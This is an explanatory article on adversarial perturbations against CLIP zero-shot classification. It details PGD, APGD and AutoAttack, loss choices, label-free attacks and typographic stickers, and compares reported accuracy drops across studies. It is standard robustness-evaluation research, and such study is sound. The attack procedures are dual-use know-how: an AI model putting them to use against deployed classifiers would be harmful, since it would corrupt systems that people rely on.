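# Adversarial perturbations against CLIP zero-shot image classification

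## How CLIP classifies an image, and what the attacker may change

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of models that OpenAI introduced in 2021 for matching images with text. Given an image and a list of written descriptions, a CLIP model scores how well each description matches the image. To use the model as a classifier, we write a description of each class and pick the one with the highest score, so the classes can be anything that can be described in words. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixels that an attacker computes to make the classifier pick a wrong description.

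Such changes sharply reduce CLIP's accuracy. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026), a paper on defending the model, reports that the accuracy of one widely used version on a group of general image datasets falls from 76.7% to 4.0% when an attacker may change every pixel value by one step out of 255.

### Training on images and captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers). A linear map at the end of each encoder gives the two vectors, called embeddings, the same number of entries and places them in a shared space. The model compares them by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1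 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Both encoders start from random weights and learn together. At each training step the model receives a batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs, and for every image it has to pick out the right caption from all the captions in the batch. It also has to find the right image for every caption. One batch therefore holds 32,768 true pairings and more than a billion false ones. Write Iᵢ and Tⱼ for the embeddings of image i and caption j, N for the batch size and s for a positive scale factor. The image half of the loss is then

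L(image) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(s·cos(Iᵢ, Tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s·cos(Iᵢ, Tⱼ)) ]

The text half of the loss swaps the roles of images and captions, and training minimises the mean of the two halves. The loss falls when an image's similarity to its true caption rises relative to its similarity to the other captions, whatever the absolute values. No term penalises changes in the embedding when the pixels change slightly. The only alteration Radford and colleagues made to the training images was a random square crop.

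OpenAI trained eight CLIP models of different sizes. Five use ResNets, a type of convolutional network, as the image encoder. The other three use Vision Transformers, which cut the image into square patches. Research on attacks mostly uses these three. Their names give the model size and the patch width in pixels, so ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are base models with 32- and 16-pixel patches, and ViT-L/14 is a large model with 14-pixel patches.

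### From class names to a label

To classify, the user writes a class prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". The text encoder embeds the prompts once, and the user stores the results for all later images. With φ for the image encoder, ψ for the text encoder and t₁ to t_K for the K prompts, the predicted class of an image x is

ŷ(x) = argmaxₖ cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ))

This is called zero-shot classification because the classifier is given no labelled examples of the task. Radford and colleagues point out that it is an ordinary linear classifier on the image embedding, except that the text encoder supplies the weights. Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

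The wording of the prompts affects accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous (in ImageNet, "crane" is both a bird and a machine), and the captions CLIP learned from are usually whole sentences. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare name. Using 80 templates, with variants such as "a photo of a big {label}", added another 3.5 points. They averaged the 80 embeddings for each class, so an attacker still faces one fixed vector per class.

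A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(s·cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ))) / Σⱼ exp(s·cos(φ(x), ψ(tⱼ)))

Here s is the same scale factor as in training, the inverse of the temperature. The temperature started at 0.07 (a scale of about 14) and was then learned during training. Radford and colleagues capped the scale at 100, which they found necessary to keep training stable.

To illustrate the effect of the scale with made-up but typical numbers, suppose a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.28 to the "dog" prompt and 0.25 to the "cat" prompt, and these are the only two classes. (Values this low are normal even when the description fits, because CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space, a separation known as the modality gap.) Multiplying by 100 gives scores, or logits, of 28 and 25. Since e³ is about 20, "dog" is about 20 times as probable as "cat",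 which gives it a probability of 95%. Without the multiplication, it would be 51%.

So the model looks confident while the two candidates lie very close together. The useful quantity is the margin, the similarity to the true class y minus the similarity to the closest wrong one:

m(x) = cos(φ(x), ψ(t_y)) − max over k ≠ y of cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ))

The margin here is 0.03. The image embedding is about 73.7 degrees from "dog" and 75.5 degrees from "cat". If a change to the image lowered the "dog" similarity by 0.02 and raised the "cat" similarity by 0.02, the margin would be −0.01, and CLIP would answer "cat" with a probability of 73%. The scale factor doesn't affect which class wins, because it multiplies every similarity by the same amount.

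### The budget

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines adversarial examples broadly, as inputs designed to make a machine learning system produce wrong outputs. Without a further limit, this definition is too easy to satisfy, because an attacker could replace a photo of a dog with a photo of a cat. Researchers therefore require the altered image to stay close to the original, assuming that a small enough change does not change the true class.

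The usual measure of a perturbation's size for CLIP is its ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, and the perturbation budget ε caps this norm. An ordinary 8-bit image stores each colour value (red, green or blue) as a whole number from 0 to 255. Software rescales these values to the range 0 to 1, which is why budgets appear as fractions with a denominator of 255.

| Budget ε | Steps of an 8-bit image | Share of the full range | A value of 120 may become |
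|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1 | 0.4% | 119 to 121 |
| 2/255 | 2 | 0.8% | 118 to 122 |
| 4/255 | 4 | 1.6% | 116 to 124 |
| 12/255 | 12 | 4.7% | 108 to 132 |

The first two are common settings in current work on CLIP. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) uses 1/255 as its light setting and 2/255 as its stronger one. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) use 2/255 and 4/255, and call 4/255 standard for ImageNet.

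The ℓ∞ limit caps how much each value may change, but not how many values may change. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the attacker may alter all of them at once. Even if each value could only go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, the number of permitted images would have more than 70,000 digits.

Carlini and colleagues concede that limits of this kind are a poor match for real threats, since an attacker rarely has a reason to keep pixel changes within a set limit. They defend the practice because it gives a precise quantity to measure, and because a model that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. Withstanding the small changes does not show that a model would withstand realistic ones. CLIP begins to fail at the smallest budget in the table, so by their argument it will almost certainly fail under more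 realistic changes too.

### The attacker's problem, and how to score the result

Schlarmann and colleagues write the task as a search. Given an image x with true class y, find a perturbation δ such that

argmaxₖ cos(φ(x+δ), ψ(tₖ)) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and x+δ a valid image

The prompts do not move, so everything depends on what the image encoder does with x+δ. In terms of the margin, the attacker needs m(x+δ) < 0. A computer cannot try all the permitted images, so attacks climb a smooth function instead. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, give the usual form:

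maximise L(x+δ, y) over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where L is normally the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y. In the two-class example the loss starts at about 0.05 and the label flips when it passes 0.69, the value at which both classes have a probability of one half. The standard way to climb is projected gradient descent (PGD), a series of small steps that raise the loss, each followed by a return to within the budget.

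This attack is untargeted, so it succeeds if CLIP predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack must make CLIP predict a specific class chosen by the attacker, who therefore minimises the loss for that class instead. A successful targeted attack also counts as a successful untargeted one if the target differs from the true class.

Clean accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly before any attack. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Ideally, robust accuracy would reflect the worst permitted change to each image, but Carlini and colleagues note that nobody can usually compute that exactly. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack could lower it. A measurement near zero must be close to the true value, but a high one may be far above it if the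 attacks were weak.

Attack success rates need more care because the denominator varies. Papers often count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, but Carlini and colleagues note that this requirement varies. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025), a paper on misleading words placed in images, defines success as any top label that differs from the true one. Taken literally, this includes images the model already misclassified before the attack. If a model classifies 700 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack leaves 350 correct, robust accuracy is 35%. The success rate is 50% if only the 700 images count and 65% if all 1,000 do. For a targeted attack, only images that end up in the chosen class count as successes, so the rate can be low even when accuracy falls sharply.

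Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attacker as one with little or no knowledge of it beyond perhaps the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box covers the cases in between. For attacks on CLIP, the practical distinction is whether the attacker has the model's weights and can therefore compute gradients. Black-box attackers, who don't have the weights, have two main options. They can query the model many times, or they can build the perturbation on a surrogate, a different model whose weights they do have, and hope that it also works on the target. Some sources use the labels differently. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey, classifies query attacks as gray-box and reserves black-box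 for surrogate attacks, and it acknowledges that this departs from tradition.

White-box access is a more realistic assumption for CLIP than it may sound, because Radford and colleagues published pretrained weights that anyone can download. An outsider may not know the class prompts, however, since the user writes them. Xing and colleagues mention work on defences that assumes the attacker has the model but doesn't know the prompts.

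### Noise, corruption, new image sources and written labels

Drawing each pixel's change at random between −ε and +ε, without using the model, can produce noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) describes an adversarial perturbation as the shortest step in any direction that changes the label, and noise as a step in a random direction. Random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out in their effect on a score, whereas an attacker picks the sign of each change so that the effects add up. For a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) calculates that random noise must be at least 15 times as large as an adversarial perturbation to cause errors. Testing with noise can therefore miss the problem. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion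 random trials, so a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

Image corruption is damage, such as blur or heavy visible noise, that researchers add to existing pictures by a fixed recipe. It often changes pixel values by far more than 4/255, but researchers do not tailor it to the model. A natural change of image source involves no tampering. The pictures come from a different source, such as drawings of objects instead of photographs.

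The difference matters because CLIP's reputation for robustness rests on its performance under natural changes. Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with ImageNet-trained models on seven datasets with such changes, and found that CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on the new sources. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) confirmed the advantage in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, CLIP's ViT-B/16 scored 77.8% and an ImageNet-trained model of the same design scored 50.9%, even though CLIP was 17 points behind on ImageNet itself. They suspect that overlap between CLIP's training data and the test sets explains part of the advantage. The advantage disappeared under corruption, and the same CLIP model's accuracy fell to 0% under iterated white-box attacks at 8/255.

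In 2021 OpenAI reported that handwritten text in a photograph could often fool CLIP. In the best-known example, which The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes, CLIP classifies an apple with an "iPod" note on it as an iPod. OpenAI traced this typographic attack to units inside the network that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. The attack fits the broad definition of an adversarial example, and Wang and colleagues list it among the attacks. But it far exceeds the ℓ∞ limit, because ink on paper changes a few pixels a great deal. Any viewer can see the text, and the attacker can write it with a pen, without computing gradients.

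In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on 1,162 photographs of objects with an unrelated word on a sticky note beside them. The model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 99.1% when the researchers had painted over the writing and 40.1% when it was legible, below the 50% expected from guessing. Across 99 models, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points. ViT-B/16 models scored between 68% and 92% on the legible notes, depending on which image collection they were trained on.

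## How an untargeted attack makes CLIP miss the true class

Unlike a sticky note, a perturbation that changes each pixel value by one or two steps is normally found using gradients. With the prompts fixed, an attacker who has the weights can compute gradients for CLIP as for any other image classifier, so Schlarmann and colleagues run standard image attacks on CLIP.

### The margin as a function of the pixels

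Scale every embedding to length 1, so that cosine similarity becomes a plain dot product. Write u(x) = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖ for the normalised image embedding and t̂ₖ for the normalised embedding of prompt k. If j is the closest wrong class, the margin is

m(x) = u(x)·t̂_y − u(x)·t̂_j = u(x)·w, where w = t̂_y − t̂_j

The vector w points from the wrong prompt to the right one. It stays fixed for as long as j remains the closest wrong class, so the pixels affect the margin only through u. The chain rule gives

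∇ₓm = (1/‖φ(x)‖) · Jᵀ(w − m·u)

Here J is the Jacobian of the image encoder, a table of how fast each entry of φ(x) changes with each pixel value, and w is the direction in embedding space that separates the two prompts. The term m·u comes from the normalisation and removes the part of w that lies along the embedding, because changing the embedding's length leaves every angle unchanged. With a margin of 0.03, this correction is tiny. Jᵀ then maps the resulting direction from embedding space back to pixels. Backpropagation, the procedure also used to train the network, computes all 150,528 entries of the gradient with one forward and one backward pass, without writing J out in full.

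For a small perturbation δ, the new margin is roughly m(x) + ∇ₓm·δ. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the attack lowers this estimate most by moving every value by the full ε against the sign of its slope. The margin then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. To reduce a margin of 0.03 to zero at ε = 1/255, that sum must reach 7.65, an average of about 0.00005 for each of the 150,528 pixel values. At that slope, changing a single value from 0 to 255 would shift the margin by only 0.00005, but the attack works because it changes every value in the direction that lowers the margin, and these small effects add up.

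### Projected gradient descent, line by line

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does all of this in one step of size ε. But because the encoder is far from linear, the slopes hold only near the point where the attacker computed them. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the slopes after each one. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as arguably the most widely used gradient-based attack. It runs as follows, where L is the loss to raise, α is the step size and xᵗ is the image after t steps.

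1. **Start.** Set x⁰ to the clean image x, or to x plus noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε for each pixel value.
2. **Gradient.** Compute g, the gradient of L at xᵗ.
3. **Sign step.** Set z = xᵗ + α·sign(g), so that every value moves by α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. **Projection.** Bring any value of z that lies more than ε from its clean value back to the edge of the budget.
5. **Valid range.** Cut anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. The result is xᵗ⁺¹, and the attack returns to line 2.

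*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) uses typical settings for CLIP, with a budget of 4/255, ten steps of 1/255 and a random start. Any two permitted settings of a given pixel value differ by at most 8/255, so ten steps can reach any permitted image from any starting point.

The table shows how three pixel values change over a short run, using invented numbers. The values are in 8-bit steps, with a budget of 2 and a step size of 1. The signs in the first column are the signs of the loss gradient. The last two columns refer to the whole image, with "dog" and "cat" as the only classes and a scale factor of 100.

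| Stage | Value A | Value B | Value C | Margin | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 120 | 254 | 30 | 0.030 | 0.05 |
| Random start | 120.4 | 254.7 | 28.4 | 0.030 | 0.05 |
| Step 1 (+, +, −) | 121.4 | 255 | 28 | 0.012 | 0.26 |
| Step 2 (+, +, +) | 122 | 255 | 29 | −0.004 | 0.91 |
| Step 3 (+, +, +) | 122 | 255 | 30 | −0.017 | 1.87 |

In step 1, value B would have gone to 255.7, which is within the budget but outside the valid range. Value C would have gone to 27.4, but the projection returned it to 28. In step 2, the slope for C changed sign and the attack began to undo its earlier change, which FGSM cannot do because it takes only one step. The label also changed in step 2, when the loss passed 0.69. The attack continued to step 3 because it is designed to increase the loss, and the five lines contain no check that stops it once the label is wrong.

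A search that only moves uphill on the loss could get stuck at a low local maximum. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested for this by running PGD from 100,000 random starts around single images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The runs ended about as far apart as random points within the perturbation budget, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher maxima than PGD does. They could not rule out isolated higher maxima, and they tested small image classifiers rather than CLIP.

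### What APGD and AutoAttack add

Later tests showed that PGD can miss many adversarial examples. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute this to two common choices, a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. With a fixed step size, the loss soon levels off, so an attack that runs for many iterations can still be weak.

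Their solution to the step-size problem is Auto-PGD (APGD), which needs only the number of iterations from the user. The first step size is 2ε, enough to move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Each update also keeps a quarter of the previous movement as momentum. APGD halves the step size at fixed checkpoints if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. After each halving, APGD restarts from the best image so far. The shrinking steps shift the search from exploring the whole permitted region to refining one spot.

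With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 defended models. The gain was modest: average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the strongest fixed-step variant and 54.00% under APGD. Switching the same fixed-step attack to a margin-type loss lowered robust accuracy to about 50.4%, so on these models changing the loss reduced accuracy several times as much as changing the step rule.

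AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any one of them succeeds:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD on a loss called DLR, aimed in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, also with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and watches the scores, for up to 5,000 queries and without gradients.

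AutoAttack's mix of attacks matters because a defence can defeat one kind of search and not another. Croce and Hein report a CIFAR-10 model that kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but 0.00% under APGD with the targeted DLR loss. On another model, FAB changed no labels, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44% and the four attacks together cut it to 18.50%. For 48 of 49 defended models, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 of them the difference exceeded 10 percentage points.

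This extra strength hardly matters against the original CLIP, since plain PGD at 4/255 already reduces its accuracy to almost zero, but it does matter against defended versions. Schlarmann and colleagues use the first two attacks in AutoAttack, with 100 iterations each, and point out that earlier work on defending CLIP had used a weaker, untargeted DLR attack.

### Three objectives

PGD and APGD will climb whatever function the attacker gives them. Three kinds are in use against CLIP.

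**Cross-entropy** is the usual one. With logits zₖ = s·cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ)), its gradient is

∇CE = −(1 − p_y)·∇z_y + Σ pᵢ·∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

The first term lowers the score of the true class, and the second raises the scores of the wrong classes, each in proportion to its current probability. With two classes, the expression reduces to −s(1 − p_y)·∇m, so a sign step on cross-entropy is identical to a sign step on the margin. With many classes, the two attacks can differ because cross-entropy raises the scores of all the plausible wrong classes.

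How widely the attack spreads its effort across classes depends on the scale factor s. Xing and colleagues write the softmax over cosines with no scale factor, as do several other papers. Over the 1,000 ImageNet classes, this would make every probability close to 0.001, because cosines that differ by 0.1 or 0.2 are almost equal after exponentiation. The attack would then push the true class below the average prompt instead of below its closest competitor, and could use much of its budget on classes that had no chance of being predicted. Su and Balogh use a temperature of 0.01, equivalent to a scale of 100, which concentrates the effort on the few nearest classes.

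Too large a scale can push p_y so close to 1 that both terms of the gradient shrink towards zero, and a computer may round them to exactly zero. The sign step then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein show this on a CIFAR-10 model whose gradient vanished for nearly every pixel value. APGD with cross-entropy lowered the model's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while AutoAttack lowered it to 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, made PGD on cross-entropy far more effective.

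The attacker mostly avoids this problem because CLIP's margins are small. At a margin of 0.03 and a scale of 100, the factor 1 − p_y is about 0.05. Even at a margin of 0.1 it is about 0.00005, which 32-bit arithmetic handles easily. Cross-entropy is therefore probably good enough against the original CLIP, but it may fail against defences that scale up the logits.

**Margin losses** avoid the probabilities altogether. The CW loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, is the highest wrong logit minus the true logit. For CLIP this is exactly −s·m, the margin turned upside down, and it is positive whenever the label is wrong. The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) also divides by the gap between the highest and the third-highest logit:

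DLR = −(z_y − max zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), with the maximum over the wrong classes i

Suppose the similarities are 0.28 for "dog", 0.25 for "cat" and 0.20 for "horse". The DLR loss is −0.03/0.08 = −0.375. The scale factor s cancels, so the loss avoids the rescaling problem. It reaches zero when the similarity for "cat" equals that for "dog". In Croce and Hein's comparison over the 43 defended models, CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR on individual models and never more than 5 points better.

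**The label-free objective** ignores the classes and pushes the embedding as far as possible from where it started:

maximise ‖φ(x+δ) − φ(x)‖ over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Xing and colleagues take this objective from earlier work by Schlarmann and colleagues and use it for a defence, but it works equally well as an attack. It needs the random start in line 1 of PGD. At the clean image, the squared distance is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero, so a search starting there would not move.

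The three differ mainly in what the attacker has to know.

| Objective | Image encoder's weights | Class prompts | True class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CW or DLR | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Label-free | Yes | No | No |

The attacker can usually identify the true class by looking at the picture, but may not know the prompts. All three attacks are white-box.

### How far the embedding has to move

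The label-free objective rests on the idea that an embedding which has moved far enough must end up with the wrong label. Geometry sets the least movement that can work. If the normalised embedding moves from u to u′, the margin against class j changes by (u′ − u)·w, which cannot exceed the length of the movement times the length of w. Bringing the margin to zero therefore requires

‖u′ − u‖ ≥ m / ‖t̂_y − t̂_j‖

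For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 minus twice their cosine. If the "dog" and "cat" prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.8 (an illustrative value), they are √0.4, or about 0.632, apart. With a margin of 0.03, the image embedding must then move at least 0.03/0.632, or about 0.047, which is an angle of 2.7 degrees.

The same condition applies to the embedding before normalisation. The boundary between the two labels is a flat surface through the origin, and the embedding must move by at least 4.7% of its length to reach it. Schlarmann and colleagues use a related inequality in the other direction. No cosine can change by more than the distance the normalised embedding moves, and they use this to show that a retrained encoder whose embeddings stay near the original ones also keeps its similarities to the prompts near their original values.

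With more than two classes, the attacker can use the smallest of these distances over all the wrong classes. The class with the nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest similarity. Suppose a third class trails "dog" by 0.04, compared with 0.03 for "cat", but its prompt has a cosine of only 0.5 with the "dog" prompt. Those two prompts are a distance of 1 apart, so a movement of 0.04 could be enough, less than the 0.047 needed for "cat". This is one reason to target several high-scoring classes in turn, as AutoAttack does. An attack on the margin alone starts by moving toward the wrong class with the highest similarity and may not switch.

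### Moving far without changing the label

The inequality gives the minimum distance the embedding must move, but a much longer movement can still fail to reverse the comparison between the two prompts, because only the part of the movement along w affects it. An embedding could move by 0.5 at right angles to w, more than ten times the minimum, and the margin would still be 0.03.

A perturbation can move the image embedding far without changing CLIP's answer. All the prompt embeddings lie in the text region, across the modality gap from the images, so they share a large component, which cancels when the attacker subtracts one prompt embedding from another. Suppose a perturbation pushes the image embedding away from the text region and lowers its similarity to both prompts by 0.1, so that "dog" falls to 0.18 and "cat" to 0.15. With the two prompts above, the embedding must have moved by at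 least 0.105, over twice the minimum needed for a wrong label, but the margin, the probabilities and the answer stay the same.

Xing and colleagues maximise an unnormalised distance, which can also grow just because φ(x) gets longer. Lengthening alone doesn't change CLIP's prediction because, as Schlarmann and colleagues note, multiplying an embedding by any positive number leaves its cosines unchanged.

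Su and Balogh compared two PGD attacks on CLIP's ViT-B/32 with a budget of 4/255, using 4,000 test images from each of six datasets. One attack raised the classification loss. The other, which needs no labels, maximised the distance between the clean and attacked embeddings. The last column below is the label-free result divided by the clean accuracy they report for the same model, so it is approximate.

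| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy under label-based PGD | Accuracy under label-free PGD | Correct labels surviving the label-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (objects) | 10 | 0.05% | 25.10% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 10 | 0.00% | 17.48% | 21% |
| DTD (textures) | 47 | 0.11% | 8.03% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 100 | 0.00% | 5.55% | 10% |
| Flowers102 (flowers) | 102 | 0.00% | 3.45% | 5% |
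| FGVCAircraft (aircraft) | 100 | 0.00% | 0.63% | 3% |
| Average | | 0.03% | 10.04% | 17% |

Pushing the embedding away from its clean position makes CLIP misclassify about five in six of the images it originally got right, without any knowledge of the classes. The attack is therefore a serious threat even when the prompts are secret. But it leaves hundreds of times as many images correctly classified as the label-based attack does with the same budget, which suggests that distance from the clean embedding is not the only factor.

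Images that survive the label-free attack are more common in datasets with fewer classes, possibly because of the geometry of the prompts. The differences between K prompts span at most K − 1 dimensions. With ten classes, that is at most nine of the 512 dimensions in ViT-B/32's embedding space, and moving an image's embedding at right angles to all nine doesn't change which of any two classes scores higher. With 102 classes, the differences span up to 101 dimensions, and there are far more class boundaries to cross. Six datasets are too few to confirm this explanation. The datasets with many classes may also have smaller margins before the attack, especially the one with 100 types of aircraft. Some images may survive because the attack starts where its slope is close to zero, so running it for more than ten steps might break more of them.

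Su and Balogh also tried the opposite extreme, a label-based attack that stops as soon as the label is wrong. They report that this moves the embedding less than a full run does, but it left the same average accuracy, 0.03%. A short movement in the right direction was therefore enough, even though long ones in a poorly chosen direction often failed.

A full run of the attack moves the embedding well past the boundary. In the two-class example, a margin of −0.05 would give "cat" a probability of 99.3%, higher than the 95% that "dog" had on the clean image. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* reports that CLIP could also be less uncertain about attacked images than about clean ones on CIFAR-10, under both AutoAttack and a CW attack at 1/255. Discarding low-confidence answers would therefore miss many attacks.

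## How far accuracy falls at one, two and four 255ths

These attacks succeed almost every time against the original CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues ran their two 100-step APGD attacks on OpenAI's ViT-L/14, using 1,000 images from each of 14 datasets. Before the attack, CLIP labelled 74.9% of ImageNet correctly and averaged 73.1% on the other 13 datasets, which include pets, cars, satellite photographs and drawings. At a budget of 2/255 both figures fell to 0.0%, and CLIP labelled only one of the 14,000 images correctly, a sketch. At 4/255 it labelled none correctly.

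A model that classifies none of 1,000 images correctly could still be up to about 0.3% accurate on the whole dataset. But the model has so little accuracy left at 2/255 that doubling the perturbation budget to 4/255 makes no measurable difference.

Schlarmann and colleagues reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 0.0% at 2/255, even though their attack could change only 3,072 pixel values rather than 150,528. They attacked the images at their original size of 32 by 32 pixels. The model takes larger inputs, so the images were presumably enlarged after the perturbation, with each value spreading over a patch about seven pixels wide.

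### One step per pixel value

Mao and colleagues' *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2023) made the 1/255 budget common. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2024) credits it as the first study of zero-shot adversarial robustness. Later papers often keep the budget and test the smaller ViT-B/32. One of them, *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), measured the undefended model as a baseline for its own defence.

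The table includes only undefended models. The averages for the last three sources cover slightly different sets of datasets, so the ImageNet column is better for comparison.

| Source | Model | Budget | Attack | Average, clean → attacked | ImageNet, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 2/255 | Two APGD attacks, 100 steps each | 73.1% → 0.0% | 74.9% → 0.0% |
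| Schlarmann and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 4/255 | Same | 73.1% → 0.0% | 74.9% → 0.0% |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | Same | 64.1% → 0.3% | 62.2% → 0.0% |
| *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* | ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | AutoAttack, APGD parts only | 64.45% → 0.51% | 59.15% → 0.04% |
| Same | ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | PGD, 100 steps | 64.45% → 3.46% | 59.15% → 0.48% |
| Same | ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | CW, 100 steps | 64.45% → 4.06% | 59.15% → 1.10% |
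| Dong and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | PGD, 20 steps | 64.90% → 7.21% | 59.13% → 1.48% |

At 1/255, average accuracy for ViT-B/32 ranges from 0.3% to 7.21%. The model and the budget are the same, so most of this difference probably comes from the attacks. Since a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, the lowest figures are the most informative. By those figures, the undefended model's accuracy is well under 1%, even when no pixel value changes by more than one step.

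The gap between attacks is much wider on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. ViT-B/32 classifies about 97% of them correctly without an attack. Its accuracy falls to 38.50% under Dong and colleagues' 20 steps of PGD, 23.64% under 100 steps in the other paper, and 3.18% under AutoAttack. The 20-step result alone would therefore overstate CLIP's robustness on these images.

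*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* reports its undefended baseline's average accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 as 0.51% in its main comparison but 5.58% in two later tables. The 5.58% is probably a copying error, because in one of those tables the results for the 16 datasets are identical to those the paper lists elsewhere for a different attack at 2/255. The 0.51% matches the individual results beside it and is close to Schlarmann and colleagues' 0.3%.

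### PCAM, where CLIP does worse than guessing

In PCAM (PatchCamelyon), the model has to decide whether a microscope image of lymph-node tissue shows tumour tissue. The two answers are about equally common, so ViT-L/14's accuracy of 52.0% without an attack is barely better than chance. It falls to 0.0% under attack at 2/255. Schlarmann and colleagues could use only the cross-entropy attack here, because the DLR loss needs at least three classes. The smaller ViT-B/32 drops from about 52% to roughly 0.1% at 1/255 in both of the other papers in the table, and Yu and colleagues report 0.11% for CLIP after 100 steps of PGD.

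These scores are far too low for an attack that only destroys information. If the perturbation removed whatever CLIP uses to tell the two classes apart, CLIP's answers would be unrelated to the truth and about half would be right. About half would also be right if CLIP labelled every attacked image "tumour". Even reversing every answer would leave an accuracy of 48%, because all the original mistakes would become correct.

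To reduce accuracy to zero on 1,000 images, the attack has to reverse about 520 correct answers and keep the other 480 or so wrong, so the attacker controls the output. CLIP's answers contain more information about the true labels after the attack than before it, because anyone who reversed them would be right every time. That information comes from the attacker, who used the true label to choose each perturbation, so it isn't evidence that CLIP can recognise tumours.

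An accuracy of zero on CIFAR-10 or STL-10 is stronger evidence that an attack pushes CLIP below chance than an accuracy of zero on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 have ten classes each, so random guessing would get about 100 of 1,000 images right, and Schlarmann and colleagues found no correct answers on either dataset at 2/255. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so guessing would get an average of one image in 1,000 right, and would get none right about 37% of the time.

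### Attacks that leave too much accuracy

Too few steps can make a model look more robust than it is, but adding steps may not help if each one is too large. The 100-step PGD attack in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* uses a step size of 1/255, the same as the budget. If it starts from the clean image, each pixel value can only stay the same or change by exactly 1/255. The attack may keep switching between these values without refining the perturbation. APGD's shrinking steps may partly explain why AutoAttack lowers the average from 3.46% to 0.51%, but AutoAttack also uses a second loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step size.

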